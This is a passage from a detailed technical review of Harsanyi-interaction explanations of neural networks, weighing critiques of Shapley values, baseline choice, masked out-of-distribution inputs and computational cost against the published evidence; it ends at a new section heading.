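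People may not read a list of interactions this way. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood the output of SHAP, the most popular tool for Shapley-based attribution, and trusted it too much. The participants didn't see interactions, so the result is a warning rather than evidence against Zhang's method. Still, a list of signed terms that partly cancel doesn't seem any easier to read.

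### Which objections to Shapley values carry over

Harsanyi interactions avoid the faults of reducing everything to one number per variable. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies d independent variables, each with an average of zero. Every variable has a Shapley value of f/d, where f is the output, even if one variable is much larger than the rest. If absent variables are set to their average, the Harsanyi formula assigns all of f to a single interaction of order d, which correctly shows that the effect is joint.

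Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) state the problem more generally in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*. They object that the Shapley value has an "excessively large null space", meaning that many changes to the scores leave every Shapley value unchanged. With ten variables, the Shapley formula reduces 1,023 numbers to ten. The Harsanyi formula keeps all 1,023, so information is lost only when the researcher discards the weak interactions.

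Work outside the lab also gives some support to the move from single variables to groups. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which covers networks that learn groups of features and attribute their outputs to those groups, proves that single-feature attribution fails even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for grouped attribution. These results support using groups in general, not the Harsanyi formula in particular.

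Faults in the table of scores carry over because both methods start from that table. Kumar and colleagues describe a dilemma over absent variables. Averaging over values that fit the visible variables requires a model of how all the variables relate, while filling in values without regard to the visible variables gives the network inputs unlike its training data.

They also show that duplicate variables cause problems. Suppose variables B and C are always equal. Counting them as one variable rather than two changes the Shapley value of an unrelated variable A, and the merged variable's Shapley value differs from the sum of the values for B and C. Harsanyi interactions change more predictably. A's own interaction stays the same, and the merged variable's interaction is the sum of those for B, for C and for the pair. But the list of salient interactions can still change, which matters when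 researchers choose the phrases or image regions by hand.

Xuanxiang Huang, Olivier Létoffé and Joao Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that is enough to fix the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) contains examples in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one does not. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends part of this to yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, proving that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. These results concern exact Shapley values, so better estimation would not help.

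*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives an example with two features, each 0 or 1. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is −1/2 or 3/2, depending on the second. For the input with both features equal to 1, only the first is relevant. But when each set of features is scored by the average output with those features held at their values, the Shapley values are 0 for the first feature and 1/4 for the second.

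From the same averages, the Harsanyi interactions are 1/4 for the first feature, 1/2 for the second and −1/2 for the pair. The relevant feature no longer gets a zero, but the irrelevant one still has the larger individual effect. The lab's kind of masking, with a baseline of 0 for both features, gives 1.5, 2 and −2, so the ranking is still wrong. The full set of interactions contains the correct answer, because the second feature's term and the pair's term cancel whenever the first feature is present. But a reader who takes the strongest single-feature term as the most important would miss it.

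*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) partly attributes the known failures to counting sets of features that an explanation should exclude, and the Harsanyi formula also runs over every subset. More recently, Létoffé and colleagues have traced the failures to the rule that assigns a score to each set. Marques-Silva, Huang and Letoffe (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, likewise argue for keeping Shapley values with a new definition of SHAP scores. Harsanyi interactions also depend on a scoring rule, so the same remedy can be applied to them. If a set scores 1 when its features guarantee the original output and 0 otherwise, the Harsanyi interactions in the example are 1 for the first feature and 0 for everything else.

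The most general negative result is about small changes to an input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods that give one number per feature and satisfy two conditions. The numbers must add up to the difference between the output and its baseline average, and for a model without interactions each feature's number must depend on that feature alone. The Shapley-based SHAP values and Integrated Gradients both qualify. Suppose a user wants to know from these numbers whether slightly raising a feature would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for reasonably flexible models,

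specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where the two terms are the worst-case rates of correct "no" and correct "yes" answers. A coin toss does equally well. The proof works by construction: for any attribution and any behaviour near the input, there is a model with both, because one can adjust the model far from the input until the attribution comes out as required.

In tests on real data, with ten networks trained per dataset and 20 inputs tested on each network, SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing. Simpler methods, such as the network's gradient, could do better on simple tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

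A list of interactions has far more than one number per variable, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. The underlying problem remains, though, because interactions depend only on the network's scores at the 2^n masked inputs. If an applicant's income is 50,000 and the baseline is 30,000, two networks can give the same scores at both values and have identical interactions, even if one network's score rises at 51,000 and the other's falls.

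The lab could fairly answer that it studies which parts of an input matter together, not what a small change would do, and a word in a sentence can't be increased slightly. The limitation does apply to numerical data. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network directly on altered inputs, and in their experiments they used the results from 20 altered copies of an input as the correct answer for each feature.

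## Does the choice of baseline decide the result?

The function f = x₁·x₂ shows how much can depend on the baseline. At the input (1, 1) its value is 1. With baseline values b₁ and b₂, the score is b₁b₂ with both variables masked, b₂ with only x₁ visible, and b₁ with only x₂ visible. The Harsanyi formula then gives

I(x₁) = b₂(1 − b₁), I(x₂) = b₁(1 − b₂), I(x₁, x₂) = (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂).

| Baseline of both variables | Fully masked score | Each single variable | The pair | Each Shapley value |
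|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | 4 | 0 |

Universal matching holds in every row, but the variables' effects change with the baseline. With a baseline of 0, the variables matter only together. With 0.5, they matter as much separately as together. With −1, each variable lowers the score on its own, and the combination more than offsets this.

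The baseline can also decide whether the list of interactions is short. In a product of ten variables, all equal to 1, an interaction can be counted as salient if its strength exceeds 5% of the strongest one's. A baseline of 0 then gives one salient interaction, 0.1 gives 11, and −1 gives 386. A baseline of 0.5 gives all 1,023, because they are equally strong.

A badly chosen baseline breaks a group of interacting variables into smaller groups, but it does not join variables that the function never combines. For example, no baseline can make x₁ and x₃ interact in the function x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. This is less reassuring for a deep network, which may combine all of its variables to some degree.

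### What the usual baselines assume

Every common way of masking rests on some assumption about what "absent" means:

| Stand-in value | Assumption | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero is neutral | In an image, zero is black, which is a colour like any other |
| Average over the dataset | The average is neutral | Grey patches can form new edges, and a yes-or-no variable gets a value such as 0.7 |
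| Blurred copy of the image | The information is in the fine detail | Coarse shapes survive |
| Mask token or fixed embedding | The model treats it as empty | The model may have learned to respond to it |
| Random draws from the data | The variables are independent | The draws may not fit the visible variables |
| Draws that fit the visible variables | A good model of the data exists | Better accuracy costs more computation |

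A black baseline gives dark regions too little weight, because masking a pixel that is already black changes nothing. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (2024) argues more broadly that black, blurred and random-noise baselines all add assumptions about colour, texture or frequency that are absent from the network's decision rule, which makes the explanations unfaithful and inconsistent. It proposes a baseline made by altering the input step by step in the direction that most reduces the network's confidence in the class. It reports that this also makes attributions more resistant to attacks that slightly alter the input.

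Tabular data has the same problem. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls Shapley values with a fixed baseline "highly sensitive" to the reference input, and warns that the choice of zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions. *FRInGe* (2026) also warns that different baselines can give qualitatively different explanations for Integrated Gradients, and describes several methods that average over many baselines. Averaging makes the result more stable, but the researcher still has to choose what to average over. In the x₁·x₂ example, drawing each masked variable as 0 or 1 with equal probability gives the same interactions as a fixed baseline of 0.5.

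Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, measured the baseline's effect on a single sentence. A version of BERT classified the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Lu tested rankings proposed by language researchers and chose one in which "confusing" contributed most to that classification, followed by "plot". When Lu estimated Shapley values by filling masked positions with random words, "confusing" and "fun" always ranked as the most influential, but "plot" and "but" were usually in the wrong place.

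A word's apparent effect can depend on which stand-ins replace the hidden words. Suppose "is fun but" is visible, and the stand-ins for the outer words are "practice" and "brief". The model gives "practice is fun but brief" a 51% probability of being negative. Restoring "plot" lowers this to 3%, so "plot" appears to count strongly against the negative verdict. With "script" and "vague" as the stand-ins, restoring "plot" lowers the probability only from 82% to 71%. The apparent effect of "plot" in the same context is therefore 48 percentage points with the first pair of stand-ins and 11 with the second.

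Lu proposes replacements that carry no information about the label. In practice, Lu gives more weight to replacements that leave the classifier uncertain, and reports that the ranking for this review then agreed with the reference in most cases.

These critics were not writing about Zhang's program, but their objection also applies to its masked scores. It applies to the lab's sparsity theorem as well, because *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* defines interactions for a given set of baseline values. A network might meet the theorem's conditions with one set and fail them with another.

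### The lab's own criterion

As early as 2021, Ren, Zhou and colleagues in the lab objected in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* that researchers chose baselines because they looked reasonable, with no way to check whether the baselines removed a variable's information. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023.

The argument starts with baselines that remove too little. Suppose a network recognises a bird by its forehead, eyes and beak together. If masking only blurs the forehead, part of the effect survives, and the formula assigns it to the eyes and beak as if they formed a separate pattern. A baseline can also add something, since blacking out all three regions may create a black line that the network responds to.

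Ren and colleagues then prove a result for functions with one multiplicative pattern, such as

f = w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3), at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4.

Here f equals w. A baseline of (2, 3) switches the pattern off and gives a single interaction of w for the pair. A baseline of (1, 1) gives a fully masked score of 2w, single-variable interactions of −4w and −3w, and an interaction of 6w for the pair. The Shapley values change from w/2 for each variable to −w and 0. In general, wrong baselines for m variables can split one pattern into as many as 2^m patterns, and the extra ones all have lower order.

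From this the team infers that the right baseline is the one that gives the fewest salient interactions:

b* = the b that minimizes Σ |Ω(x)|, with the sum running over the inputs x,

where |Ω(x)| is the number of interactions for input x that exceed a threshold. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest adequate explanation. They also offer some evidence that interactions track information in the input. In one comparison, the average interaction strength was 5.53 for normal images and 0.23 for white noise.

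Counting every interaction takes too much computation for images, so the team instead penalized low-order effects, since wrong baselines produce too many low-order interactions. They measured how much the score changed when they unmasked a variable with few others visible (up to 20% of the variables for images and up to 50% for tables), and adjusted the baseline values by gradient descent to make these changes small. Starting from zero or from the dataset average led to similar baselines for all but a few variables. Learning took about an hour for a table with 12 variables and almost four hours for small photographs.

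This substitute penalizes low-order effects, which pushes the explanation towards larger groups of variables. That is in tension with the lab's later work, in which Chen and colleagues found that different networks share interactions among few variables more often than they share interactions among many.

### How the learned baselines performed

The team's main test on real images asked how much interaction strength remained after they masked random parts of an image. They took the total strength in the masked image, subtracted the total in a white-noise image, and divided by the total in the original. Lower values are better. They used 20 images from each of two datasets:

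| Baseline | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Dataset average | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Draws that fit the visible parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The learned baseline did best on both, as expected, since the team had trained it to reduce a closely related quantity. Zero was the worst baseline for digits, where masking parts of an image left more interaction strength than the original had. The dataset average was the worst for photographs. Yet Li and Zhang later used zero for digits and the dataset average for photographs of faces and birds. If its measure is sound, some of the lab's best evidence for sparse interactions comes from poor baselines.

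The team also wrote 100 functions with known baselines of 0 or 1 and recovered the correct baseline for 98–99% of the variables. On functions from earlier research, in which they could determine 61 baselines, they recovered 87–92%. In a third test, they computed Shapley values for functions built from sums and products. All the values were correct with learned baselines, compared with 83% when the baseline was zero and 73% when it was the average.

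These results depend on what counts as correct. One test function is 3.2x₁x₂ + 1.5x₃(x₄ − 1). At the input (1, 1, 1, 0), a baseline of 1 for x₄ assigns −1.5 to the pair x₃ and x₄, so each gets a Shapley value of −0.75. A baseline of 0 assigns the whole −1.5 to x₃ and nothing to x₄. Either baseline gives two interactions at this input, but the test accepts only the answer from the baseline of 1. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that one can also read the function as three patterns. They choose the reading with two because it is simpler, so the test defines correct answers by the same rule that the method uses to find them.

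Two other tests depended less on the rule, and their results were mixed. In the first, the team built two versions of a decision tree for digits and calculated the correct Shapley values from its structure. On one version, learned baselines gave 96.8% correct values, compared with about 93% for the alternatives. On the other, learned baselines gave 90.87% and the alternatives 90.82–90.86%, which is no real difference.

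The second test used adversarial examples, images altered to mislead a network. The team started the baseline at the altered image and checked whether learning moved it closer to the original. For two networks trained on digits, the baseline's distance from the original fell from 2.33 to 0.43 and from 2.53 to 1.15. For photographs it fell only from 1.19 to 1.11. The digit results are striking, but it's hard to see them as evidence about absence, because a baseline close to the original picture still contains the digit and lacks only the attack.

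### Is the sparsity built in?

A researcher who picks the baseline that produces the fewest interactions will find few when counting them. In the extreme case, the baseline equals the input, so masking changes nothing and every interaction is zero. The explanation is then as short as possible but gives no information about the network. Ren and colleagues allow baselines to differ between inputs, and for a single input, their criterion, taken literally, can be met by setting the baseline equal to the input.

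Using one baseline for many inputs largely prevents this, because the baseline cannot equal all of them. For example, the function x₁·x₂ has four possible inputs of zeros and ones. Across all four, a baseline of (0, 0) gives one interaction in total, while (1, 1) gives five. The criterion therefore correctly rules out (1, 1), even though that baseline gives no interactions for the input (1, 1).

But for the function "x₁ or x₂" the totals are reversed, with five interactions for (0, 0) and one for (1, 1), so the criterion represents the absence of both variables by setting them to 1. If 1 means "owns a house", an applicant whose housing status is masked is treated as a homeowner. Ren and colleagues accept such baselines in their test functions because they define absence as the state that activates the fewest patterns. This definition is coherent, but most people would mean something else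 by leaving a variable out.

The circularity objection is weaker against the general finding of sparsity. A shared baseline for ten variables has only ten numbers, while each input has 1,023 interactions, so adjusting the baseline can't make an arbitrary network look simple. The lab also restricts the adjustment. In the paper on sparse concepts, Ren and colleagues started from the dataset average for tables and text and from black for digits. For the table of television news, they let each value move by at most a tenth of the variable's standard deviation. On 20 inputs from that table, the learned baselines gave fewer strong interactions than the dataset average did. They acknowledge that sparsity depends on the baseline as well as the network, and call the best choice of baseline an open problem.

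The results therefore need sorting by how the lab set the baseline. Ren and colleagues used learned baselines in the sparse-concepts paper, which probably helped shorten its lists of interactions. Li and Zhang used fixed values and still found few salient interactions. Their result is better evidence because nobody had tuned the masking to shorten the list. *HarsanyiNet* (2023), a paper on a network designed to compute Shapley values in one pass, also found that most interactions in several ordinary networks were close to zero. It computed their strengths the same way as the sparse-concepts paper, so it is not clearly independent of that paper's choices.

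For language models, the 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues uses a fixed embedding, which avoids this form of circularity. But the search for AND-OR interactions is circular in another way, because it directly looks for short lists of interactions. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, the AND interactions from their search were sparser than plain Harsanyi interactions, and networks shared more of them. Plain Harsanyi interactions, with a baseline chosen for reasons other than sparsity, are a better test of how sparse a network's own interactions are. One option is a baseline that carries no information about the label, as Lu's rule requires. Another is the low-confidence baseline in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*.

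### The comparison that would settle it

Fixed baselines answer the objection of circularity, but the result could still depend on which baseline is chosen. A network could have thirty salient interactions with a black baseline and thirty with a grey one, with hardly any in common. Both explanations would be sparse, but at most one could be the list of patterns the network has learned.

The direct test is to compute the interactions for the same networks and inputs under several baselines and report how many salient ones overlap. With ten variables and four baselines, this takes about 4,100 runs of the network per input, which is feasible even for fairly large models. The result could be compared with the overlap Li and Zhang found between different networks. If changing the baseline within one network left less overlap than that, the choice of baseline would matter more than the choice of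 network. If nearly all the salient interactions remained under every baseline, most of the objection would no longer hold.

The lab has come close to running this test. It compared average and learned baselines on the television news table, using the same network and inputs, but plotted the interactions' strength, not which variables they contain. Its image comparison covers five baselines but reports only total strength. It isn't clear whether anyone has run the full test. Without its result, Li and Zhang's evidence supports the claim that networks have few salient interactions under a given baseline, but not the claim that a different baseline would give the same interactions.

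## Do masked inputs reveal how the network normally works?

Even if every baseline gave the same interactions, those interactions could all be artefacts of masking, because most masked inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those the network normally receives. With ten variables, 1,023 of the 1,024 scores come from masked inputs. The score of the complete input enters only the interaction among all ten variables, so every other interaction is computed entirely from masked inputs.

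Doubts about masked inputs apply most to low-order Harsanyi interactions, which are computed from the most heavily masked inputs. In a ten-word sentence, the Harsanyi interaction between "not" and "good" uses only scores from versions in which the other eight words are masked. Yet the lab considers low-order interactions the most reliable. Low-order OR interactions use lightly masked inputs instead. For a single word, the OR formula in the 2023 paper by Ren and colleagues reduces to the change in the OR part of the score when only that word is masked. The lab's current method uses both types, but its search still relies on all the masked inputs.

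No choice of baseline removes the problem. If two variables are always equal in the data, such as the same temperature recorded twice, masking one of them at the input (1, 1) gives (b₁, 1) or (1, b₂). These are realistic only if both baseline values are 1, and then masking changes nothing. Words in a sentence and regions of a picture are seldom exact copies, but they constrain each other more loosely, so a replacement that is ordinary by itself can still fail to fit the words or regions around it.

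### What happens outside the data

Variables in real data constrain each other, so the data fills only a thin region of the space of possible inputs. Researchers call this region the data manifold. The lab's masking is off-manifold, meaning that its explanations depend on the network's outputs for inputs outside this region. On-manifold explanations use only realistic inputs.

In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2021) showed that off-manifold explanations can hide a network's reliance on a sensitive attribute. They trained a network on census records of about 49,000 people to predict from 13 features whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when they switched a person's recorded sex. The retrained network was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for 98.5%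 of the data. Its off-manifold Shapley value for sex was nevertheless zero, while the on-manifold values were similar for both networks.

Frye and colleagues were criticizing Shapley values, but this result also applies to Zhang's program, because any Harsanyi interaction that includes a variable the network ignores is zero. An auditor would find no interactions involving sex, although the second network treats people almost exactly as the first did, presumably by inferring sex from other features. One could reply that zero is the right answer, since the second network doesn't use the sex column.

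That reply does not apply to Frye and colleagues' experiment on outliers, where the correct explanation was known. They generated 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden number. In the rest, the first five features were readings of its opposite. A detector identified these outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation should give those five features the five largest Shapley values. Off-manifold explanations did not do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while on-manifold explanations made far fewer errors. The off-manifold method replaced hidden features with values from other data points, which broke the pattern that the detector checks and so produced new outliers. A fixed baseline can also break such patterns, but Frye and colleagues did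 not test one.

Vision researchers call a related problem missingness bias, meaning that the mask itself shifts the network's prediction. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) gives an example, reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), in which researchers removed random regions from a picture of a flatworm. The network then classified it as a crossword puzzle, which the pattern of blank squares resembles. The textbook adds that removing pixels at random can change a classification more than removing them in an orderly way. The lab's procedure includes every possible pattern of removal, including scattered ones.

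The remedy in the 2022 paper depends on the type of network. A convolutional network needs a value at every pixel, but a vision transformer processes a picture as patches labelled with their positions, so researchers can drop patches instead of painting over them. When patches were dropped from the flatworm picture, a small vision transformer kept its original label or gave a reasonable one. Vision transformers have since become common, so this remedy is more widely available. But ResNet and VGG, which Li and Zhang used in their experiments on sparsity and transfer, are convolutional. Dropping patches also gives the network less of the picture than it usually gets in training.

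The lab can fairly answer that masked outputs aren't just noise, because noise would produce many strong high-order interactions and the lab finds few. But masking can also affect outputs systematically. Suppose a network ignored a picture's content and lowered its score by the same amount for every grey square. The formula would then give ten equally strong interactions of order 1 and no others. This list would be sparse and would recur across pictures and across any networks that responded to masking in the same way. Real lists contain interactions of different strengths among several variables, so this response can't explain everything in them. Still, sparsity and transfer don't measure how much of a list comes from the mask.

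### The cost of realistic replacements

The main alternative is to fill each gap with values that fit the visible variables. Frye and colleagues supported it with a retraining test on survey data about drug use. Their original model predicted whether a person had ever taken LSD from that person's use of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 sets of features, so that no model had missing inputs. Shapley values calculated from the accuracy of these models agreed with the original model's on-manifold values.

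However, retraining produces different models. Their accuracy shows which drugs help to predict LSD use, not how the original model makes its predictions. Frye and colleagues themselves say that on-manifold values reflect the information in a feature rather than the model's algebraic dependence on it.

A small example shows what this costs. Let the model be f = x₁, let x₂ always equal x₁ in the data, and let both have an average of 0. A second model, g = x₁ + 5x₁(x₁ − x₂), gives the same output as f on all real data, because the bracket is then zero. At the input (1, 1), the Harsanyi interactions are:

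| Model | Treatment of a hidden variable | x₁ | x₂ | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | Replace with 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f | Fill in from the other variable | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| g | Replace with 0 | 6 | 0 | −5 |
| g | Fill in from the other variable | 1 | 1 | −1 |

For f, replacing masked inputs with 0 gives the right answer, since f does not use x₂. Filling in x₁ from x₂ gives x₂ an effect of 1, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. It also gives an interaction of −1, which corrects for double counting but is not something f computes. For g, replacing masked inputs with 0 gives an interaction of −5 that has no effect on any real input, while filling in realistic values gives the same results for g as for f.

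With more copies, the realistic method can also destroy sparsity. If ten variables always share one value, every non-empty set of them gives a score of 1, and all 1,023 Harsanyi interactions are 1 or −1, although the model uses only one of the variables. A single OR interaction would describe the same scores but still wrongly suggest that the model uses all ten. Using this on-manifold method would therefore mix correlations in the data into what the lab presents as the network's own patterns.

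In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Bloebaum and Minorics propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It limits inputs to a chosen region, such as where data is dense, without otherwise making the hidden features fit the visible ones. They acknowledge that narrowing the region makes the explanation less affected by the model's odd behaviour outside the data, but also less accurate about what causes the output.

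They tested ManifoldShap on records of 6,172 criminal defendants. One model used only race, and an altered version relied on a made-up, correlated column when inputs were unrealistic. They report that their method is robust to such changes and stays close to the correct values. In the example above, though, a region narrow enough to exclude (0, 1) and (1, 0) would bring back the false effect of x₂.

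### Should a network cope with missing parts?

Ren and colleagues explicitly assume in their sparsity theorem that the network can handle masked inputs, with its confidence rising on average as more of the input becomes visible. They argue that this assumption is reasonable because real classifiers often have to deal with occlusion, where one object hides part of another. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), which applies interactions to language models that judge legal cases, repeats the assumption.

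The argument is somewhat convincing for photographs, although a parked car hiding a dog's legs looks different from a grey square covering them. It's weaker for legal cases, since courts don't normally receive case descriptions with key words blanked out. The condition also concerns average confidence, which can rise steadily even if many of the individual outputs that the interactions depend on are artefacts.

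Researchers can instead make masked inputs familiar by training on them. BERT was trained partly by filling in masked words, so its training inputs already included the mask token. For models without such training, Frye and colleagues trained a second network to predict the first one's output from partly masked inputs, marking hidden features with −1, a value absent from the data. On handwritten digits, its mean squared error was 0.0121, compared with 0.0448 for off-manifold replacement. This measure favours the second network, because on-manifold values minimize it by definition. The second network also learns to infer hidden features from visible ones, so it would give x₂ the same false effect in the example above. Training the original network on masked inputs removes the need for a second network but changes the one the researcher wanted to explain.

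A defender of the lab could also argue that masked inputs don't need to be realistic, because a network is a function with an output for every possible input, and the lab describes that function on 2^n of them. This is a sound defence of the claim that a few interactions reproduce the scores on masked inputs, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the network uses those interactions when it processes an ordinary sentence. The models f and g behave identically on all real data, yet masking gives them different interactions.

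### How the lab masks words

The lab's first paper on language models, *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled*, replaced masked words with the padding token of OPT-1.3B, on the grounds that this token has no meaning. Padding normally fills out short texts to a common length, and developers usually set models to ignore it, so a padding token in the middle of a sentence is an unusual input.

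Ren and colleagues later tested OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B on 1,000 text passages from a question-answering dataset. Each passage had at least 30 words, and they masked at most ten meaningful ones, so at least 20 words stayed visible. This makes the inputs less strange than a fully blanked text. But they discarded passages if masking all ten words lowered the log odds of the next word by less than a set amount, between 1 and 3 depending on the model. Their results therefore can't show how often masking fails to reduce a model's confidence.

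Those models are now several generations old. The lab has since tested newer ones and switched from masking tokens to masking embeddings. *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (2024) replaced the embeddings of all the tokens in a masked word with a baseline embedding. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) did the same with newer open models, including Qwen3-8B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and described the baseline as a "no-information state".

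The lab checks these explanations by their fit. Both Lou and colleagues and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* compare the scores predicted from the interactions with the model's actual scores on all the masked versions of a prompt. But the fit could be just as close if the model treated the baseline embedding as a strange foreign word. The lab does not appear to have checked whether its masked text is realistic, or whether the baseline really carries no information for the model. A simple check would be to mask "green" in "he is a green hand" and compare the model's score for "beginner" with its average score when ordinary words such as "farm" or "hired" fill the gap. No independent group seems to have published such a check on a current language model.

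Comparisons between models provide some indirect evidence. Lou and colleagues found that different language models often share interactions on the same prompt, and that more advanced models share more of them. The shared interactions mostly raised the score of the target word, while the positive and negative effects of the others largely cancelled out. This agreement makes it unlikely that all the interactions are quirks of individual models. It is weaker evidence against shared artefacts, since models trained on similar text may react to a meaningless embedding in similar ways.

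Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) at Tongji University, whose group includes a co-author of the lab's first language-model paper, address this objection in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*. They acknowledge that zero and average baselines can introduce out-of-distribution signals. They claim that a dedicated mask token avoids this, but give no measurements to support the claim. The GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA models they studied learned to predict the next token rather than to fill in masked words, so there's little reason to expect a mask token to be neutral for these models.

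Their experiments do offer a way to compare behaviour on masked and ordinary text. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Wang and colleagues compared the strongest 10% of interactions in each model, which would overlap by 10% by chance. For a LLaMA student with 7 billion parameters, the overlap with the teacher was 21% before distillation and between 22% and 32% afterwards, depending on the method. Learning to imitate the teacher on ordinary text therefore made the two models' responses to masked text only slightly more alike. However, with 13 variables the strongest 10% is 819 interactions, many of them probably weak, and weak interactions differ between networks anyway.

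Another of their results suggests a closer connection. They added a penalty on interactions among many words during distillation, and report that this improved the students' performance on ordinary instructions with all six distillation methods. Changing how a model responds to masked text can thus improve its normal performance. But the penalty may have helped only by making the students less sensitive to missing words, which could happen even if the individual interactions are not patterns that the model uses.

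## Can interactions be computed for more than a dozen variables?

Wang and colleagues' experiments at Tongji used 13 variables, which takes 8,192 runs of the network for every prompt. Each further variable doubles the number of runs, so exact computation soon becomes hopeless:

| Variables | Network runs | Time at 1,000 runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 second |
| 20 | about 1.05 million | about 17 minutes |
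| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 12 days |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 35 years |

Computing only some of the interactions can take far fewer runs than computing all of them. A single AND interaction among k variables takes 2^k runs, however long the input is, because everything outside the group stays masked. A researcher can measure the interaction between two words of a 1,000-word review in four runs. Measuring all the single words and pairs takes about 500,000 runs, or a little over eight minutes at the speed in the table. Adding the triples brings the total to about 167 million runs and nearly two days.

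Stopping early breaks universal matching because the list then omits any effect that needs four words together. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) accepts this loss in a study of attention heads, the components of a language model that pass information between words. One layer of GPT-2 has 12 heads and therefore 4,096 subsets, but computing the terms for single heads and pairs requires only 79 of them. The paper defends the cut partly by noting that its three-head terms were negative, which it interprets as redundancy, but a negative term can still be large.

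Zhang's lab has mostly kept the complete list of interactions and reduced the number of input variables instead. It has little choice with AND-OR interactions, because the search that splits the scores between the two types works on all of them at once.

### Ten stones on a Go board

In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, Zheng, Deng and Zhang explained how the Go program KataGo evaluates a position. They had it play 40 moves against itself. Professional players then chose five white and five black stones as the variables, and all the other stones stayed on the board. Zheng and colleagues say they limited the number of variables to reduce computation. For film reviews, they chose ten words by hand.

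Leaving most of an input in place keeps the masked versions more realistic, but it changes what the interactions mean. If the variables in a set B are always visible, the measured interaction of a set S is

I_B(S) = Σ I(S ∪ T), with the sum running over every subset T of B,

where the interactions on the right are those a researcher would get by masking B's members too. In the "not good" example, suppose "not" always stays visible. The measured effect of "good" is then 2 − 3.5 = −1.5. This correctly describes what "good" does after "not", but the pattern "not good" has vanished from the list.

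When about 30 stones on the Go board are left in the background, each reported interaction can be the sum of a billion others. A position with few interactions overall will also have few among any ten of its stones. But a position with few interactions among ten stones may still have many overall, because these can cancel out or combine into a few sums. So the lab's counts for ten selected image blocks or phrases can't show how many interactions the network has for the whole picture or prompt.

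### What grouping does to an attribution

A researcher can also cover a longer text by treating each phrase as one variable. The choice of phrases then affects the result, and Zheng and colleagues set out to explain how. They call a group of variables a coalition and say a conflict arises when a coalition's attribution differs from the sum of its members' attributions.

In another invented example, a network has just two interactions for "not very good": −2 between "not" and "good", and −3 among all three words. The Shapley values are −2 for "not", −1 for "very" and −2 for "good". There are at least three answers to how much "very good" contributes:

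| Treatment of "very good" | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Two variables, with their Shapley values added | −3 |
| One variable, with the Shapley value recalculated | −2.5 |
| Coalition attribution of Zheng and colleagues | −2 |

Their coalition attribution counts only the interactions that contain the whole group, and gives the group a share in proportion to its size:

φ(S) = Σ (|S| / |T|) · I(T), with the sum running over every T that contains all of S,

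where I(T) includes both the AND and the OR interaction of T. Here only the three-word interaction qualifies, and "very good" gets two-thirds of −3. Zheng and colleagues prove that the difference between this number and the sum of the Shapley values comes entirely from interactions that contain some but not all of the group's members. In the example, the missing −1 is the half of the "not" and "good" interaction that belonged to "good".

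However, the proof doesn't explain the −2.5 that a researcher gets by merging words to save runs. The interaction between "not" and "good" contributes −1 whether or not "good" is merged with "very". The change comes from the three-word interaction: as separate words, "very" and "good" receive two of its three shares, or −2, but as one variable they receive one of two shares, or −1.5. Zheng and colleagues introduce the conflict as a disagreement between two ways of dividing an input, but their theorem is about a new measure that differs from the recalculated Shapley value.

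They also propose ways to check whether a network treats a group of variables as a unit. One measure is the share of the members' total interaction strength that comes from interactions containing the whole group. For networks trained on functions with known patterns, this share averaged 0.948 for groups that the function never splits and 0.013 for groups that the function never uses whole. For a large version of BERT, "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.743, while "rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in two, scored 0.425.

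This could help a researcher choose between groupings, but it doesn't reduce the amount of computation. Calculating the share requires the interactions among the separate words, and grouping was supposed to avoid computing those.

### A network built to be explained

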